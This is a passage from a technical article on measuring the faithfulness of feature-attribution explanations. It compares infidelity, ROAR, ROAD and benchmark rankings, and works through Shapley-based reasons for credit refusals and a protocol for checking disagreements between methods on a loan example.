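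$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

In this version, $\phi$ is a change per unit, so we have to divide an occlusion score by the feature's distance from the baseline. For usage in the phone bill, this gives 0.1/1.01, or about 0.099. The predictions for a small and a large reduction in usage are:

| Reduction in usage | Actual fall in the bill | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by occlusion |
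|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1.01 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient has no error for the small reduction and occlusion has none for the large one. Whoever chooses the perturbations therefore also chooses the winner. Using both doesn't produce a compromise. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity, which for a single feature is

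$$\phi^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}[I^2]}$$

If half of the reductions are 0.005 and half are 1.01, the best value is about 0.099, the same as for occlusion. The large changes dominate because the errors are squared.

### Removing features and retraining

Remove and retrain (ROAR) is meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers use the explanation method to rank the features of every example, remove the highest-ranked ones (for example, the top 10 percent), and train a new network from scratch on the altered data. They compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on data with a random 10 percent of features removed. If the method found important features, accuracy should fall further than with random removal. In a related test, they keep only the top features and check how well a new network learns from them.

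The new network was trained on altered inputs, so it no longer makes errors just because they are unfamiliar. But it isn't the network we wanted to explain. If we removed the source tags that the classifier used to recognise horses and then retrained, the new classifier could learn to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy might barely fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that correctly highlighted the tag.

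*Unifying VXAI* notes that ROAR also doesn't directly assess the explanation of a particular prediction. It requires a lot of computation too, since comparing five methods at five levels of removal means training 25 new networks, plus five for the random control.

Remove and debias (ROAD) avoids retraining by replacing removed pixels with noisy estimates of their values. *Smaller is Better* (2025) prefers it for this reason and because it avoids giving the network unfamiliar inputs. ROAD probably only makes the inputs less unfamiliar, because an image with estimated pixels is still not a real photograph.

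### How a method's rank changes with the metric

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. They covered images, 3D medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three types of network for each. The table shows how some of the methods ranked on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

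| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| LRP attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| KernelSHAP | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 17 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and LRP attention applies relevance propagation to attention weights. In this study, sufficiency measures whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction.

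A researcher who used only sufficiency would pick LRP, which ranked between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness metrics. LRP attention came first on ROAD and last on sufficiency. Part of this difference may come from the networks tested, because attention methods work only on transformers, while the other methods ran on all three types of network. That explanation doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which ranked 5th on insertion and 14th on deletion, two tests that differ mainly in direction.

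Occlusion and KernelSHAP did poorly on deletion and infidelity, so perturbation methods don't always score well on perturbation tests. KernelSHAP scored whole image regions, and Klein and colleagues found that its results depended strongly on how they divided the image. The circularity of testing a perturbation method with perturbations matters most when both change the same features in the same way.

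Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would, at a significance level of 10 percent. They did in only about 27 percent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), but in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and expected gradients. Agreement among metrics does not mean that a method performs well, since most of the faithfulness metrics rated KernelSHAP poorly on images.

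Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many metrics and reporting each method's average rank and its spread. This is better than picking one metric, and it makes expected gradients a reasonable first choice. However, five of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove features in order of importance, so an average gives that kind of test the most weight. The ranks also only compare the methods with each other, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how faithful any method is in absolute terms.

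Later work has not produced an agreed metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* quotes a 2025 study that found some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### What each criterion leaves open

*Navigating Disagreement* argues that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate, but a list of scores doesn't specify what it is supposed to be accurate about. The paper analyses eight criteria, all of which test a fixed model, so ROAR is not among them:

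| Criterion | What a good score means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The attributions predict how much the model's score changes | Which changes to test |
| Faithfulness correlation | Groups of features with larger total attributions have larger effects when replaced | The size of the groups, the baseline and the absolute size of the effects |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the selected features lowers the score | Whether those features are enough by themselves |
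| Area over the perturbation curve | Removing the top features first lowers the score quickly | What replaces them and when to stop |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise in the top features changes the score | How much noise to add, and whether the score should rise or fall |
| Sufficiency | Keeping only the selected features preserves the score | Whether other features would do as well |
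| Insertion | Restoring the top features first recovers the score quickly | Which baseline to start from |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise in the other features leaves the score unchanged | How much noise to add, and whether the top features matter |

Sufficiency here is the test from the ERASER benchmark, not the one with the same name in Klein and colleagues' study.

The paper proves with a small example that three of these criteria can conflict. A model with four features has a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations compete, and the last two criteria look only at each one's top two features:

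| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first is guaranteed a perfect infidelity result because it consists of the occlusion scores, and infidelity here tests only the removal of single features. But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20, because the model relies on combinations of features.

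More measurement would not resolve this conflict, since all nine numbers are exact. Validation helps when two procedures estimate the same quantity and one does it badly, but these criteria define different quantities. The paper concludes that we have to choose between them based on what the explanation is for. The example shows that such reversals are possible, and Klein and colleagues' rankings suggest that they are common in practice.

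### The reasons in a credit refusal

*Navigating Disagreement* applies this argument to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, a requirement that stayed in place when the rules were revised in 2026. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may choose how to select these reasons.

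Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on Shapley values. It groups related features into factors, calculates how much each factor contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. The paper examines two of the choices involved in this procedure.

The first is the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. The paper argues for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation supports this choice by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other compares the applicant with everyone who applied,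 so the rules allow the paper's choice but don't require it.

The second choice is how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default (the model's raw score) by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
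|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting card use alone would lower the score more than correcting either of those. If the lender had recorded card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution, because it would leave out two factors that each trigger the same penalty, like the redundant smoke detectors. The paper leaves the choice unresolved. A lender could treat the two factors as one, which would put the pair first in the table with a value of 4. But the applicant couldn't tell from the notice whether correcting one of them is enough.

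### A checking protocol

Sarpong and Commey propose four checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output score and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

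The order makes sense because the first two checks take almost no compute, while the third may require many more runs. But the second check leaves out the path and the perturbation distribution. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline would pass all of the checks, yet they disagree because they use different paths.

A plain gradient and KernelSHAP can't pass the second check, because the gradient has no baseline. Sarpong and Commey use this pair as their example of methods we shouldn't expect to agree. The protocol is still useful because it separates the differences we can remove from those we can't.

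### The protocol applied to a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model calculates a risk score from an applicant's missed payments $M$, recent loan applications $Q$ and card use $U$, the average percentage of the limit in use on two cards:

$$s = 10\cdot\min(M, 3) + 2Q + 3\cdot\max(0, U - 60)$$

The bank converts the score $s$ into a probability of default, $1/(1 + e^{-(s-40)/10})$, and refuses anyone with a score above 40, which means a probability above 50 percent. An applicant has five missed payments, four recent applications and card use of 62 percent. Her score is $30 + 8 + 6 = 44$, so the bank refuses the loan.

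Two analysts explain the decision. The first calculates the gradient of the probability and gets 0.048 for applications, 0.036 for each card and 0 for missed payments. The second runs KernelSHAP on the risk score, using a typical applicant as the baseline (one missed payment, four applications and 50 percent card use). She gets 20 for missed payments, 6 for card use and 0 for applications. The two explanations rank missed payments and applications in opposite order.

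**Same score and features.** The first analyst switches to the risk score, which changes the gradients to 2 for applications and 1.5 for each card. The order stays the same because the probability always rises with the score. He then combines the two cards into one feature, with a gradient of 3 per percentage point. Card use now ranks above applications, as it does in KernelSHAP.

**Same baseline.** The applicant wants to know why she was refused, so the second analyst replaces the typical applicant with a typical approved one, who has no missed payments, three applications and 40 percent card use. Applications now get a score of 2 instead of 0. They got 0 before only because the typical applicant had also made four. To put the gradient on the same scale, we can multiply it by the applicant's distance from the new baseline:

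| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times distance from baseline | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Applications | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Card use | 3 | 66 | 6 |

Neither analyst's numbers contain approximation error, because the gradient involves no sampling and KernelSHAP needs only eight runs to be exact with three features. With 30 features, the second analyst would have to sample the combinations and compare her result with one from a larger sample.

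The two methods now agree about applications and about which ranks higher, applications or card use. They still disagree about missed payments because they measure different changes. One missed payment more or less doesn't change the score, since the penalty stops rising at three, but having no missed payments would lower it by 30. The two numbers for card use differ because the gradient estimate extends the current slope down to 40 percent, while reductions below 60 percent don't change the model's score.

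We could remove even these differences by choosing a closer baseline. If the reference profile matched the applicant except for card use of 60 percent, the last two columns would both show 6 for card use and 0 for the other features. But we would then be asking what a small reduction in card use would do, instead of how she differs from a typical approved applicant.

A deletion test with the approved profile as its baseline wouldn't help the applicant either. It would favour the KernelSHAP ranking, because replacing her missed payments first lowers the score from 44 to 14. Which change to test depends on what she wants to know:

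| Question | Change to test | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which difference from a typical approved applicant matters most? | Missed payments from 5 to 0 | 14 | Approved |
| Would correcting one wrongly recorded missed payment help? | Missed payments from 5 to 4 | 44 | Refused |
| Would correcting three of them help? | Missed payments from 5 to 2 | 34 | Approved |
| Would paying off some card debt help? | Card use from 62 to 60 percent | 38 | Approved |

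If her record is correct and she wants to reapply soon, the last change is the one to test. It also shows how far she has to go, since at 61 percent her score would be 41 and the bank would still refuse her. The result applies only to the bank's model, and a lower card balance may not make her more likely to repay the loan.
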